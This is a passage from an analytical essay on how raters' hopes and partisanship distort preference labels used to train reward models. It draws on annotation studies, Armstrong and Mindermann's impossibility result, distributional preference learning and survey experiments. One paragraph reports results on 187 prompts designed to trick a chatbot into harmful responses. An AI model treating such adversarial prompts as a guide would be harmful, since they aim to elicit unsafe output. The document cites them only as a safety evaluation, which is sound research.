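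Some motives belong in the judgment. Fleisig and colleagues describe an experiment in which annotators judged either whether an outfit matched a description or whether it broke a dress code based on that description. Annotators were less likely to say that an outfit broke the code than to say that it had the features the code prohibited. Fleisig and colleagues suggest that annotators considered possible consequences, such as a penalty for the wearer. A developer who changed the violation labels to match the factual ones might remove a leniency that people want the rule to have.

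### People with a stake may know more

Having a stake in a subject can be how a person comes to know about it, even if it can also distort their judgment, as the philosophers who required disinterest worried. Fleisig and colleagues make this argument by separating two meanings of "bias". In statistics, a biased annotator's labels differ systematically from the true value, while in ordinary speech a biased person is prejudiced. If developers treat the average label as the truth, anyone whose labels are far from the average is biased in the statistical sense, and it is easy to assume that they are prejudiced too.

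Suppose nine raters see a harmless joke in a message. The tenth belongs to the group the message mentions and recognizes a phrase people use to threaten that group. The tenth label is furthest from the average, but it is the only one based on understanding the message. Fleisig and colleagues point out that in such a case the average may reflect prejudice.

The tenth rater has a stake in detecting abuse because they have faced it, and the same experience taught them to recognize it. A developer who recruited only disinterested raters would lose that knowledge. The other nine raters may not be disinterested either, since people who never face abuse may prefer to believe it is rare.

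Fleisig and colleagues want developers to treat lived experience as a form of expertise, as they already treat medical training. They argue for this but don't test whether affected raters judge better. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which community insiders labeled gang-related language differently from academic annotators. We would expect this if insiders understood the language better, but the difference alone does not show who was right.

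The argument applies only partly to the minimum wage. A cook who lost hours after the rise and a cleaner who could give up a second job know things about it that most raters do not, so they are well placed to judge what a useful answer should mention. Their experience is less help in judging whether employment fell across Minneapolis, because nobody can observe that from a single workplace.

### When a stake misleads

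The cook's employer also has inside knowledge, and has a reason to blame the rise for cuts the restaurant would have made anyway. Someone who has received threats for years may mistake an innocent remark for a threat, and someone in a feud has a reason to report the other person's posts. These labels may be as far from the average as the well-informed label in the previous example.

What annotators know can mislead them even when they have no stake in the answer. In one sentence that Aroyo and Welty had annotated, a physician identified the relationship between hemophilia and a joint disease. Medical experts labeled the sentence as stating that one causes the other because they knew this to be true, while the crowd read it more literally. Across all the relations, the experts were no more accurate than the crowd (79% against 81%).

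The quality checks that perspectivists recommend offer little protection against organized raters. Aroyo and Welty mark a worker as low quality only if the worker consistently disagrees with the crowd and does not generally agree with any other worker. They report that their measures are more than 90% effective at identifying low-quality workers. Honest minorities pass this test because their members tend to agree with one another, but twenty activists who decided to mark every post by an opponent as hateful would pass for the same reason. Fleisig and colleagues suggest checking whether raters agree with their own earlier answers and limiting how many items each person labels. The activists would pass the first check because their answers would be consistent, and a limit on each person does little to stop a group.

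Careless raters can go undetected too. Xu and Jurgens note that some annotators choose labels strategically to maximize their pay. If several of them always click the first response to finish sooner, they will agree with each other unless the developer shuffles the responses. A strict test of self-consistency would catch some of them, but it would also exclude honest people. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about a quarter of the time across four language tasks.

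Giving more weight to confident raters, which Cabitza and colleagues suggest as one way to combine labels, could worsen the bias from motivated labels. If Kunda is right, the hopeful rater feels objective and may report high confidence in A.

### What perspectivists concede about error

Perspectivists accept that some labels are wrong. Plank gives a slip of attention as an example. Xu and colleagues define errors as labels that people give for "invalid reasons", such as sloppiness, misunderstood instructions or a technical fault. Fleisig and colleagues observe that an annotator might reasonably label a painting of a bird "painting" or "bird", but not "cat".

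Perspectivists admit that they cannot reliably separate annotation error from variation in judgment. Cabitza and colleagues leave open when this is possible at all. Xu and colleagues, citing a study of errors in language inference data, note that annotators' written reasons help without fully solving the problem. They also cite an analysis of two preference datasets that found disagreement in more than 30% of the examples and attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases to pure annotation error. Motivated labels could make up a large or small part of the rest.

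The hopeful rater's label doesn't fit any of these examples of error. The rater paid attention, understood the instructions and clicked the response they intended. Plank's definition of variation assumes that people "usually provide their best judgements", and in one sense the hopeful rater did, because they sincerely thought that A had better support. A loyal rater who chose A while suspecting that B was more accurate did not give their best judgement, at least if the task asked about accuracy. Plank's assumption therefore excludes the loyal rater's deliberate misreport but not the hopeful rater's self-deceived one, although both add the same claim to the training data.

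Cabitza and colleagues come closer to the problem of motivated labels when they list confirmation bias and overconfidence among the reasons why ratings differ. They do not say whether a developer should keep a label that confirmation bias produced. One could extend Xu and colleagues' "invalid reasons" to cover such a label, since wanting something to be true is not a reason to believe it. But to apply this wider criterion, a developer would have to know why the rater chose the label.

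Fleisig and colleagues avoid some of this difficulty by advising developers to decide where variation is acceptable, and to say so, before labeling begins. They draw on a distinction between descriptive tasks, which invite annotators' own opinions, and prescriptive tasks, which ask everyone to follow the same guidelines. For the minimum wage prompt, a developer could set guidelines for the account of the evidence and invite opinions on emphasis and length. Raters could then disagree about how much to emphasize low-paid workers, but a confident denial of job losses would break the guidelines whatever the rater's motive. The developer would still have to decide what the studies show, and Fleisig and colleagues want such decisions to be explicit so that people can contest them.

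## Formal results on what labels alone can reveal about motive

Whether a developer should correct a label or preserve it as legitimate variation depends on why the rater chose it, but the label records only the choice. Several formal results show that no number of labels is enough to determine raters' reasons from their choices alone.

### Three terms in one label

The earlier extension of the choice formula treated a rater's belief about accuracy as one quantity, whether evidence or hope had produced it. To study motive, we need to separate the two. The log-odds of picking A, log(P(A)/(1 − P(A))), then become a sum of three terms:

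log-odds of A = f + v + m

The factual difference f is how the two responses compare in accuracy on the rater's reading of the evidence, multiplied by how much the rater cares about accuracy. The evaluative difference v covers everything else the rater values in an answer. The last term, m, is the pull toward the congenial answer, the one the rater wants to be true or wants to be seen to endorse. (These terms assume β = 1.)

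In the minimum wage example, suppose f is −1.0, because B describes the evidence better, and v is +0.4, because the rater likes A's focus on low-paid workers. A pull of +1.2 brings the total to 0.6, which gives a 65% chance of picking A. Without the pull, the total is −0.6 and the chance is 35%. Setting v to zero as well would erase a real preference, lowering the total to −1.0 and the chance to 27%.

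A developer can do this calculation only by knowing all three terms. If the rater judged hundreds of similar pairs, the developer could estimate the 65% precisely, but this would fix only the sum. At least three different raters fit it:

| | f | v | m | Chance of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful rater | −1.0 | +0.4 | +1.2 | 65% |
| Mistaken rater | +0.2 | +0.4 | 0 | 65% |
| Rater who values A's emphasis | −1.0 | +1.6 | 0 | 65% |

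Subtracting 1.2 from everyone's log-odds would lower all three chances to 35%. That is the right figure for the hopeful rater. It is also right for the mistaken rater, but only because a correct reading of the evidence happens to lower their factual term by the same amount, from 0.2 to −1.0. It is wrong for the rater who values A's emphasis, who has already read the evidence correctly and still picks A 65% of the time. A developer who wants informed judgments can therefore sometimes confuse hope with honest error and still get the right target, but confusing either with a value gives the wrong one.

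Leaving the labels unchanged also leads to errors. A developer who assumes there is no pull and knows that f is −1.0 will infer that the hopeful rater's evaluative term is 1.6, four times its real size.

### Behavior does not determine values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a much more general version of this point. They model a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function specifies how much the person values each action in each situation. The planner turns those values into behavior, and it includes the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A rater's concern for accuracy and for low-paid workers belongs in the reward function, while the bias that comes from hope belongs in the planner. A planner and a reward function are compatible with someone's behavior if together they produce it.

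"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that for any behavior and any reward function, some planner would produce that behavior from that reward function. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behavior. A developer could therefore assume that a rater values only misinformation and still account for every label the rater gave.

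The assumptions give the learner full knowledge of how the environment works and what the person would do in every possible situation, so it has nothing left to learn from further observation. Some other ambiguities in learning values are less serious. For instance, doubling every reward does not change which action is best, and observing a rational person in enough different environments can resolve other ambiguities. But observing an irrational person in more environments may not resolve this one.

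The possible harm is also large. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues. It implies that, whatever an AI system does, there is some reward function under which its result falls short of the best achievable by at least half the largest possible shortfall. Every reward function is compatible with the observed human behavior, so observation can't rule out that reward function.

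### Why simplicity does not settle it

On its own, the theorem might not worry a practical developer. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, but scientists choose a simple one and often predict well. The paper's main argument is that a preference for simple explanations does not help in the same way here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They then construct three absurd explanations of a person's behavior:

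- The person values nothing, and the planner just contains a record of what they do.
- The person values doing exactly what they do, and does it perfectly.
- The person values doing anything else, and always chooses the worst option by their own standards.

Any compatible explanation has to generate the person's behavior, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest program that does so. Each absurd explanation adds only a little code to that program, so its length is close to the minimum.

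Every sensible explanation also has an opposite of about the same length that fits the same behavior. Reversing both the sign of the reward function and the planner's response to that sign leaves the behavior unchanged. For example, the same labels fit a rater who wants accurate answers and usually recognizes them, and a rater who wants inaccurate answers and usually fails to pick them.

These results assume a "reasonable" programming language, one in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code. The sensible explanation would be the simplest in a language built to express it in a single character, but whoever built that language would already need to know the explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider measures of complexity that count a program's running time. Under these measures, the explanation in which the person values nothing is still among the simplest, and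 the other two are as well if a further assumption holds.

Their last step, which they argue for but do not prove, is that any explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones. It would have to specify, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for something, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, between and within cultures, about which behavior is irrational, so a reasonable explanation must include choices that the behavior does not settle.

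This conjecture is open to doubt. Human behavior is very complex, so a reasonable explanation may also be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate that behavior. Similarly, in physics, one could explain everything that happens by putting the whole history of the universe into its initial conditions, without using any laws of nature, but few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics.

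The mirror image is harder to dismiss because it does not depend on the conjecture. An explanation and its mirror image predict a rater's clicks equally well. But a value learner keeps the reward function and tries to improve on the planner, so if it chose the mirror image, it would pursue the opposite of what the rater wants.

### What assumptions can add

People judge each other's motives, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to value and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions, and think that a learner given a few of them might infer the rest from data. For instance, assuming that people are at least somewhat rational would rule out the mirror-image explanation, in which people consistently act against their own values.

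It is uncertain how many assumptions a learner would need. Armstrong's (2020) AI Alignment Forum post, *Learning human preferences*, describes an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario. In the optimistic one, developers label a few examples of biases and preferences, and the system generalizes from them well enough to use psychology papers, encyclopedias and fiction. Without that start, it could treat these texts as just more human behavior to predict, much as a listener might not treat a dishonest politician's speech as a source of facts.

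In the pessimistic scenario, biases and preferences overlap too much for a few examples to separate them. Armstrong suggests that the brain may use much of the same machinery for both. The system would then sort the labeled examples correctly but make large errors on new kinds of cases, and greater intelligence would not help, because the categories are poorly defined. For example, the hopeful rater may hope that the policy eliminated no jobs because they care about low-paid workers.

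Horter and colleagues' bias detector relies on something like the optimistic scenario, because it uses a language model, trained on human writing, to recognize distorted judgments. Such a model may do well on biases that most people would recognize. But people disagree about which raters are biased on the minimum wage, so the model's training text contains conflicting assumptions.

In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin proposes comparing what people do with what they approve of. If someone's actions and approvals differ while their preferences and beliefs stay the same, the difference may reveal a bias, provided the bias affects actions and approvals differently. Preference labels are a form of approval, so a developer would need to compare them with an action, such as which answer the rater consults before deciding whether to look for a second job.

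### When a known bias helps

A learner that models a bias correctly may learn more from a biased person than from a rational one. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated eight kinds of irrationality in small decision problems and gave the learner the correct model of each. For seven of the eight, some degree of irrationality revealed more about the simulated person's values than perfect rationality did, provided the learner saw enough behavior. The exception was a distorted perception of gains and losses.

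In the longest runs on randomly generated problems, optimism was the most informative bias. In one grid world, for example, a rational person moves away from a dangerous hole whichever of two prizes is worth more, while an optimist risks the hole to reach the more valuable prize and so reveals which one it is. This helps explain why fitting β did not help with the optimists that Ghosal and colleagues simulated, since β does not capture the direction of people's errors.

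When Chan and colleagues had a learner treat systematically biased people as merely noisy, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behavior and kept its initial guesses. Identifying the kind of bias often improved on this, even when the learner misjudged the bias's strength. For labels, this suggests that a rough model of labelers' pull toward congenial answers could be better than none, if that pull exists.

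These experiments used only simulated people. Chan and colleagues explain that with real people, they would have no independent record of what their subjects valued and could be mistaken about which biases affected them. The results therefore show what a developer could gain from knowing a rater's bias, but the labels do not reveal that bias.

### What happens when developers pool the labels

A reward model usually learns from many raters' labels without data on who gave which label. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but is missing from the model's input, including differences in values, different instructions and irrationality. Their mathematics therefore treats a rater's hopes and a rater's values in the same way.

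Standard preference learning provably ranks responses by the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, and a model that can give any response any score.

Of the same 100 raters, 42 chose the confident no (A), 30 the summary of mixed evidence (B) and 28 the confident yes (C). Suppose everyone who favors a confident answer ranks B second, and everyone who favors B ranks their own side's confident answer second.

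| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | – | 42% | 60% | 51% |
| B wins | 58% | – | 72% | 65% |
| C wins | 40% | 28% | – | 34% |

B scores highest, although A has the most first choices. The two camps' hopes partly cancel out, because hopeful raters in each camp prefer the mixed summary to the other camp's answer. This result depends on the mix of supporters and opponents among the raters. With 80 supporters and 20 opponents behaving the same way, A would win with an average of 68% against B's 65%.

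The Borda count also gives raters an incentive to misreport their preferences. Suppose 30 of the 42 raters who favor A falsely pick C over B whenever those two appear together. B's average falls to 50%, and A wins with 51%. If all 42 do it, C, their last choice, wins with 55%. A loyal rater who votes this way gives labels that reflect neither their beliefs nor their preferences.

The Borda count also doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, response A is worth 10 to 60% of raters and 0 to the rest, B is worth 3 to 90% and 1 to the rest, and C is worth 2 to everyone. Their average values are 6, 2.8 and 2. A majority prefers A to either alternative, but B ranks highest because 90% of raters prefer it to C.

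No method that relies only on comparisons can always recover the average values. Suppose A is worth 0 to everyone, while B is worth 3 to half the raters and −1 to the other half. On average, B is better by 1. If B were worth 1 to half the raters and −3 to the other half, it would be worse by 1. Raters would split evenly in both cases, so the labels would be identical.

The learned ranking matches the average values if the hidden influences act as random noise that affects all responses alike. Congenial pull doesn't meet this condition because it favors particular answers.

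Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a method called distributional preference learning, which estimates a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. In one version, each response has a mean score μ and a spread σ, and the chance that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

where Φ again turns a number into a probability. A large spread suggests that something unrecorded affects how raters judge the response.

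One test of the method used a mix of labels for two goals, helpfulness and harmlessness, without indicating which goal applied to which label. When the model was trained on labels for only one goal, the responses accounted for 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness and 77% for harmlessness. The figure fell to 53% for the mixed labels, so the method detected that the data lacked some information.

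The spread also helped with safety. On 187 prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful responses, an ordinary reward model trained on the mixed labels scored the harmful response higher than the safe one 25% of the time. A distributional model that scored each response near the bottom of its estimated range did so 13% of the time, but its accuracy in judging helpfulness was two percentage points lower.

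Applied to motivated labels, the method could flag A and C as responses whose scores depend on who is judging. It could not show whether hope or values caused the difference. It would also miss a hope that nearly all the raters shared, because their labels would agree.

### Data that would separate the explanations

To separate the three raters who each pick A 65% of the time, a developer needs data on which they would differ. One option is to ask which response is more accurate, apart from which is better. Another is to present the same claim with the partisan sides reversed, for example by crediting the wage rise to the party the rater opposes. If hope affects the factual answer in full, and reversing the sides reverses the pull without changing anything else, the chances of picking A would be:

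| | Original question | Accuracy only | Sides reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful rater | 65% | 55% | 14% |
| Mistaken rater | 65% | 55% | 65% |
| Rater who values A's emphasis | 65% | 27% | 65% |

The accuracy question separates the rater who values A's emphasis from the other two, and the reversal shows which of those two is hopeful. Neither test alone can tell all three raters apart.

Both assumptions could fail. A rater who supports minimum wages in general may hope that the rise caused no job losses whichever party introduced it, so changing the party would barely change how much that hope affects the label. Raters who see both versions may also notice the test and try to look consistent. A developer can avoid this by showing each version to a different random group, but the comparison then estimates the average effect of motive in a group and can't identify which individual labels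 are motivated.

Knowing what raters believed beforehand can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, a poker player with a very strong hand. Her opponent Bob can beat her only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been playing confidently. Alice might stay in because she wants the money and trusts the odds. She might also stay in because she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, and she thinks his confidence means he has the cards. These opposite aims lead to the same move. Watching her play when she knows Bob's hand would help an observer tell which aim she has, but the observer would still rely on assumptions about how people behave.

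A developer could similarly ask raters in advance how they think the minimum wage affects jobs and which researchers they trust. Both answers matter, because someone who distrusts certain researchers may reject their findings without wanting them to be false. *The Fake News Effect* (2020) identifies distinguishing motivated reasoning from Bayesian updating, the rational revision of beliefs in light of evidence, as one of two major challenges in designing experiments on the subject.

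The order in which people receive information can also offer a clue to motive. In *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, Little and Nunnari (2025) start from the principle that order should not affect the final beliefs of someone who updates rationally. But if learning which party supports a proposal changes how people want to interpret other information, it may matter when they learn it. Little and Nunnari therefore vary both the partisanship of real endorsements for ballot propositions and when participants see them. A developer could adapt the idea by telling some raters which party is behind the wage rise before they read the responses, and telling others afterwards.

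Paying raters for accuracy could help to identify the loyal rater, who suspects that B is more accurate but picks A anyway. If the payment outweighs the wish to support their side, the loyal rater should switch to B on the accuracy question. The hopeful rater sincerely believes that A is more accurate, so the same payment may not change their answer.

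## Experiments that separate what people believe from what they want

Political scientists have tried paying partisans for accurate answers, though in surveys and not in rating tasks. They wanted to know why partisans' answers to factual questions often favor their own party. US unemployment fell from 7.1% in 1980 to 5.5% in 1988, under the Republican president Ronald Reagan. *You Cannot be Serious* (Prior, Sood and Khanna, 2015) describes a 1988 national survey in which only about 30% of strong Democrats said that unemployment had improved, compared with more than 80% of strong Republicans. The Democrats may have sincerely believed otherwise, or they may have been unwilling to give Reagan credit.

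### Paying for correct answers

Prior and colleagues ran two experiments on nationally representative samples. The first was completed by 618 people in 2004 and the second by 1,511 in 2008. Participants in each answered five questions about economic conditions, such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt. George W. Bush was president both times, so Republicans had a reason to make the economy look better than it was, and Democrats had a reason to make it look worse. A randomly chosen group could earn $1 per correct answer in 2004 and $2 in 2008. In 2008, the researchers offered another group no money but told them in writing that the questions had right and wrong answers and asked them to be as accurate as they could.

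Partisan bias here is the percentage of answers that erred in favor of the respondent's party, minus the percentage that erred against it. The figures below leave out independents and anyone whose questions mentioned Bush by name.

| | Congenial errors | Correct | Uncongenial errors | Partisan bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both surveys, no incentive | 39.6% | 32.3% | 28.1% | 11.5 |
| Both surveys, payment | 34.8% | 36.5% | 28.7% | 6.1 |
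| 2008 only, no incentive | 38.3% | 33.2% | 28.4% | 9.9 |
| 2008 only, payment | 34.1% | 35.7% | 30.3% | 3.8 |
| 2008 only, appeal | 34.9% | 33.5% | 31.6% | 3.4 |

Payment cut the bias by almost half across the two surveys, mostly because people got more answers right. The estimated reduction of 5.4 points is imprecise, with a standard error of 2.6.

In 2008 the appeal worked about as well as the money, and a developer could add one to rating instructions for free. But the appeal hardly changed the share of correct answers. It reduced bias because people made fewer congenial errors and more uncongenial ones. Labels that changed in this way would bias a reward model less toward either side, but they would not make it any better at identifying the right response.

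In two experiments reported in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), Bullock, Gerber and colleagues paid people small amounts for correct answers and also for answering "don't know." The payments sharply reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers, and respondents often recognized that they didn't know. A partisan who has no idea of the answer but must give one may as well give the party's. Rating tasks that offer only A or B force the same kind of guess, so a paid "can't tell" option might remove some labels that look partisan but don't reflect any belief.

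### What the shrinking gap shows

The review article *Partisan Bias in Surveys* uses "cheerleading" to describe respondents who believe one answer but give another to support their party. The loyal rater in the minimum wage example does this. The payment studies are good evidence that some people cheerlead, but the drop in bias doesn't measure how many, because payment can also change the answers of people who were careless rather than insincere. Prior and colleagues point out that someone who doesn't know the unemployment rate may guess it from which party holds the White House. With money at stake, the same person may search their memory for longer or find a better way to guess.

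The results for political knowledge support cheerleading as at least part of the explanation. The incentives reduced bias among people who knew a lot about politics but made no difference among those who knew little, which fits the idea that people can withhold an inconvenient answer only if they know it. Without incentives, more knowledgeable respondents were also more biased, but with incentives they were not. So informed partisans will give up some of their extra bias if they are offered $2 or politely asked to be accurate. A developer who treats well-informed raters as the standard of good judgment should at least ask them to be accurate first.

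Mentioning Bush in the questions roughly halved the effect of the incentives, though a drop of this size could easily have occurred by chance. If the drop is real, an appeal for accuracy will have the least effect on prompts that name a politician or party.

Paying raters for correct answers also requires an answer key. The government publishes an unemployment rate, but to pay for correct answers about the Minneapolis wage rise, a developer would have to declare one reading of the research correct. Raters would then earn money by guessing what the developer thinks. More modestly, a developer could mix paid questions with known answers among the ordinary ones to see on which topics payment changes raters' answers.

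### Different beliefs without different wishes

About half the bias in the two surveys remained when respondents were paid. The remainder is not necessarily motivated reasoning, because partisans also differ in what they already believe. In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argue that the standard experimental designs often cannot support causal conclusions about motive, because different prior beliefs can produce the same results.

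Suppose that two raters don't care whether the wage rise cost jobs. The first thinks it 80% likely that it did not, and the second thinks this 20% likely. Both read a report of no job losses from an unfamiliar source, which they give an even chance of being reliable. A reliable source always reports the truth, while an unreliable one is equally likely to report either finding. If p is the rater's prior probability that there were no losses, Bayes' rule gives

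P(reliable, given the report) = 0.5p / (0.5p + 0.25) = p / (p + 0.5)

The first rater now thinks the source is 62% likely to be reliable, and the second thinks it is 29% likely. Both reasoned correctly from their starting beliefs, but an observer who knew only that the first voted for the rise and the second against it would probably see bias in the 33-point gap.

The objection also weakens the test that reverses the partisan sides in a claim. A rater who thinks the other party's policies usually backfire has a reason to expect job losses when told that party was responsible for the rise. They may change their answer without wanting either answer to be true.

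Prior beliefs can themselves come from years of wishful thinking, so a fair inference today doesn't prove that motive played no part earlier. This history may not matter much to a developer who only wants accurate labels. It matters a great deal if the developer plans to discard motivated labels, because a detector that confuses unusual beliefs with wishes will discard the labels of honest people who have read different studies.

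### Inferring motive from trust in a source

Michael Thaler's *The Fake News Effect* uses a design that makes prior beliefs irrelevant. Participants estimate a number, such as the US murder rate at the end of Barack Obama's presidency, given the rate when he took office. Their guess should be the number they think is equally likely to be too high or too low. They then receive a message that the true answer is above or below their guess. The message comes from either True News, which is always right, or Fake News, which is always wrong. Participants don't know which, and have to estimate the chance that it was True News. Better estimates raise their chance of winning a $10 bonus.

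By the participants' own account, "above" and "below" are equally likely to be true, so p from the previous example is 0.5 for everybody, whatever number they guessed. They can't learn anything about the source from either message, so someone who follows Bayes' rule will trust both equally. If Republicans trust "above" more than "below" on the murder rate, and Democrats do the reverse, a difference in prior beliefs can't explain it.

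Thaler ran the experiment online in 2018 with 987 people who passed attention checks, 897 of whom preferred one party to the other. They rated messages that favored their party as 9.1 percentage points more likely to be True News than messages that went against it (standard error 0.6 points). The effect was statistically significant on eight of nine political topics and larger for stronger partisans. Trust in messages on neutral topics fell in between. A preregistered replication a year later confirmed the main results. Participants trusted Fake News about 6 points more than True News, because their first guesses tended to err in the direction they favored and Fake News messages pointed further in that direction.

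This is much better evidence of motive than a party gap in survey answers. It also suggests that the pull can be small. Thaler's model adds a motive term to the log-odds of trusting a message, much as the three-term formula added m to the log-odds of picking A. If trust centers on 50%, a gap of 9.1 points implies a pull of about 0.18 toward welcome messages and 0.18 away from unwelcome ones. In the earlier example, the hopeful rater's pull of 1.2 raised the chance of picking A from 35% to 65%. A pull of 0.18 would raise it only to 40%.

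We might expect more motivated reasoning in a real rating task than in Thaler's experiment, where participants had money at stake and read a single bare sentence. A fluent answer that cites studies gives people more material to build the kind of case Kunda describes.

The design is limited as a tool for developers because it needs numerical answers and the researcher has to assume which answer each party wants. It also measures an average over thousands of judgments, so a developer could use it to find topics where motives influence raters' labels, but not to identify individual motivated labels.

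A news quiz described by Nieman Lab is closer in form to a preference label. Researchers showed people a true story and a fake one and asked which was more likely to be true. Outside an election period, people were 4% more likely to choose the true story if it favored their party. In the days before the 2020 US presidential election, they were 11% more likely. Prior beliefs could account for the 4%, since a story that favors a party also tends to fit what its supporters think. They explain the increase less naturally, unless they changed just as quickly. Labels on political prompts may therefore depend on when the developer collects them.

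### When values change beliefs

The experiments so far have treated what people believe and what they care about as separate. Liu and Ditto (2013), in *What Dilemma?*, argue that people often settle a moral conflict by adjusting their factual beliefs to fit their moral view.

*Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, by Liu, Wojcik and Ditto, describes the two main studies. The first surveyed more than 1,500 people about capital punishment, embryonic stem cell research, harsh interrogation and teaching high school students about condoms. Participants judged how right or wrong each policy was regardless of its consequences, for instance whether the death penalty is wrong even if it prevents violent crime, and then answered questions about its consequences. On all four issues, the more wrong people thought a policy was in itself, the fewer benefits and the greater drawbacks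 they expected from it, and few people said that a policy was wrong but effective.

A survey like this can't show whether moral views shape factual beliefs or the reverse, since people may call the death penalty wrong because they think it fails. In the second study, participants therefore read an essay arguing that capital punishment is inherently moral or inherently immoral. The essays did not mention deterrence, wrongful convictions or any other consequence. Participants who read that it was immoral came to see it as more wrong and became more inclined to think that it kills innocent people and does little to prevent crime. Those who read the opposite essay shifted the other way in both their moral judgments and their factual beliefs.

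The payment studies suggest one reason to doubt this result. The description mentions no reward for accuracy, so some participants may have used the factual questions to express their new moral view. An essay on the wrongness of execution might also have reminded readers of wrongful convictions they already knew about, in which case their answers would have changed because of evidence rather than their moral view. Repeating the experiment and paying participants for accuracy would help with the first problem but not the second.

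If the influence is real, asking raters about accuracy separately will not isolate the factual component. The rater who values A's emphasis, for example, has a factual term of −1.0 and an evaluative term of 1.6, for a total of 0.6. Suppose that a quarter of the evaluative term (0.4) is added to this rater's answer about accuracy, which then has log-odds of −0.6 instead of −1.0. The developer subtracts −0.6 from 0.6 and concludes that the evaluative term is 1.2. The developer has then recorded the other 0.4, which reflects the rater's values, as a belief about employment, and a later factual correction would erase it.

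Raters may not regard motivated reasoning as a mistake. *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief* reports three studies in which people treated moral considerations as legitimate grounds for believing things the evidence doesn't support, such as a friend's innocence. Someone who thinks this way could feel they owe it to low-paid workers to believe the hopeful answer. Telling them to be accurate might not change their mind, because they think they already are.

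### Confident wording and factual errors

Raters can also misjudge accuracy when they have no stake in the answer. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, generated model outputs that varied in assertiveness and complexity and had people evaluate them. Overall preference scores reflected many kinds of error but underrepresented factual errors and inconsistency. Raters preferred the more assertive outputs, and assertiveness also distorted their judgments when they were asked to identify errors. The paper offers preliminary evidence that training on such preferences makes models more assertive.

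In the minimum wage example, a rater might think A more accurate than B because A sounds confident, and an opponent of the rise might prefer a confident yes for the same reason. A developer who saw only these two labels would suspect partisanship. Rewriting A in B's tone, without changing the claims, would show how much of A's appeal came from the wording.

The finding on errors matters more for designing a rating task than the one on preferences. Designers can easily split "which is better?" into one question about accuracy and another about everything else, but tone will still affect the accuracy answers, so someone has to check the claims against sources.

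### Checking facts before asking for a preference

The experiments suggest a two-step procedure. First, people other than the raters check the factual claims in both responses. The raters then read the responses with the verdict and say which is better. The developer stores these two judgments separately, so that a model can learn accuracy from the verdict and qualities such as emphasis and length from the preference.

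In the first step, checkers should see each claim on its own and in neutral wording, so that an assertive style can't hide an error. They should have a paid option to say that the evidence doesn't settle a claim. For the minimum wage prompt, they might find that A's flat denial goes beyond what the studies support.

The table shows how the second step would affect the raters who each picked A 65% of the time. The loyal rater has the same three terms as the hopeful rater, but the loyal rater's pull comes from supporting a side, so the verdict doesn't reduce it.

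| | No verdict | Verdict half accepted | Verdict fully accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful rater | 65% | 50% | 35% |
| Mistaken rater | 65% | 50% | 35% |
| Rater who values A's emphasis | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Loyal rater | 65% | 65% | 65% |

None of the experiments above tried this sequence on raters, so these figures illustrate the reasoning and aren't precise predictions. Still, the procedure has an advantage over a bias detector, which has to infer why someone chose A. The verdict corrects mistakes whether they come from hope or honest error, so nobody has to tell the two apart. The raters also revise their own judgments, so the developer doesn't have to invent an informed opinion for them.

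It is optimistic to assume that raters will fully accept the verdict. *Sorting fact from fiction* (2026), a study of how people judge news on politicized subjects, found that higher trust in institutions was associated with weaker motivated reasoning. Raters who distrust institutions may therefore be the least likely to believe the verdict, even though their labels may need it most. Choosing raters with higher cognitive ability is not a reliable substitute. In the same study, cognitive ability improved people's judgments overall but amplified motivated decisions on some topics, and people showed more motivated reasoning on more complex topics.

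Other raters may defer too much and pick B because they take the verdict to indicate the right answer. A developer can test for this by editing A until it is accurate, while keeping its directness and its focus on low-paid workers. Raters then no longer have to weigh accuracy against other qualities, so their choice between the edited A and B is better evidence of what they value. The edit takes extra work, and the resulting label applies to a response the model never wrote.

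Paying raters to judge accuracy doesn't distinguish the loyal rater from the rater who values A's emphasis, since both would say that B is more accurate and that A is better. Whether that matters depends on whether supporting one's side counts as a value that an assistant should learn from, which no experiment can decide.

Motives can also affect how important a rater thinks a fact is. A hopeful rater who is told that A overstates the evidence can agree but decide that the overstatement is minor. The developer has no verdict to show them on this point, because how to weigh accuracy against clarity or compassion is a question of value. The checkers also have hopes that could bias them, and Thaler's results give no reason to think they are exempt. A panel with equal numbers of supporters and opponents of the rise would cancel only some of these biases.

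The procedure has the least effect when checkers conclude that the evidence is unsettled. Raters then learn that either answer is defensible, so a rater who hopes for one answer can keep their original label.

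## What audits of rating data show about filtering raters

Having people check the facts before raters compare responses helps only with labels not yet collected. For an existing dataset, the developer can audit the ratings and filter out labels from raters who contradict themselves, don't stand by their choices or disagree with everyone else. Such audits have found many unreliable labels, but the common checks don't test for motive, and some of them remove honest dissenters.

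### Raters who contradict themselves

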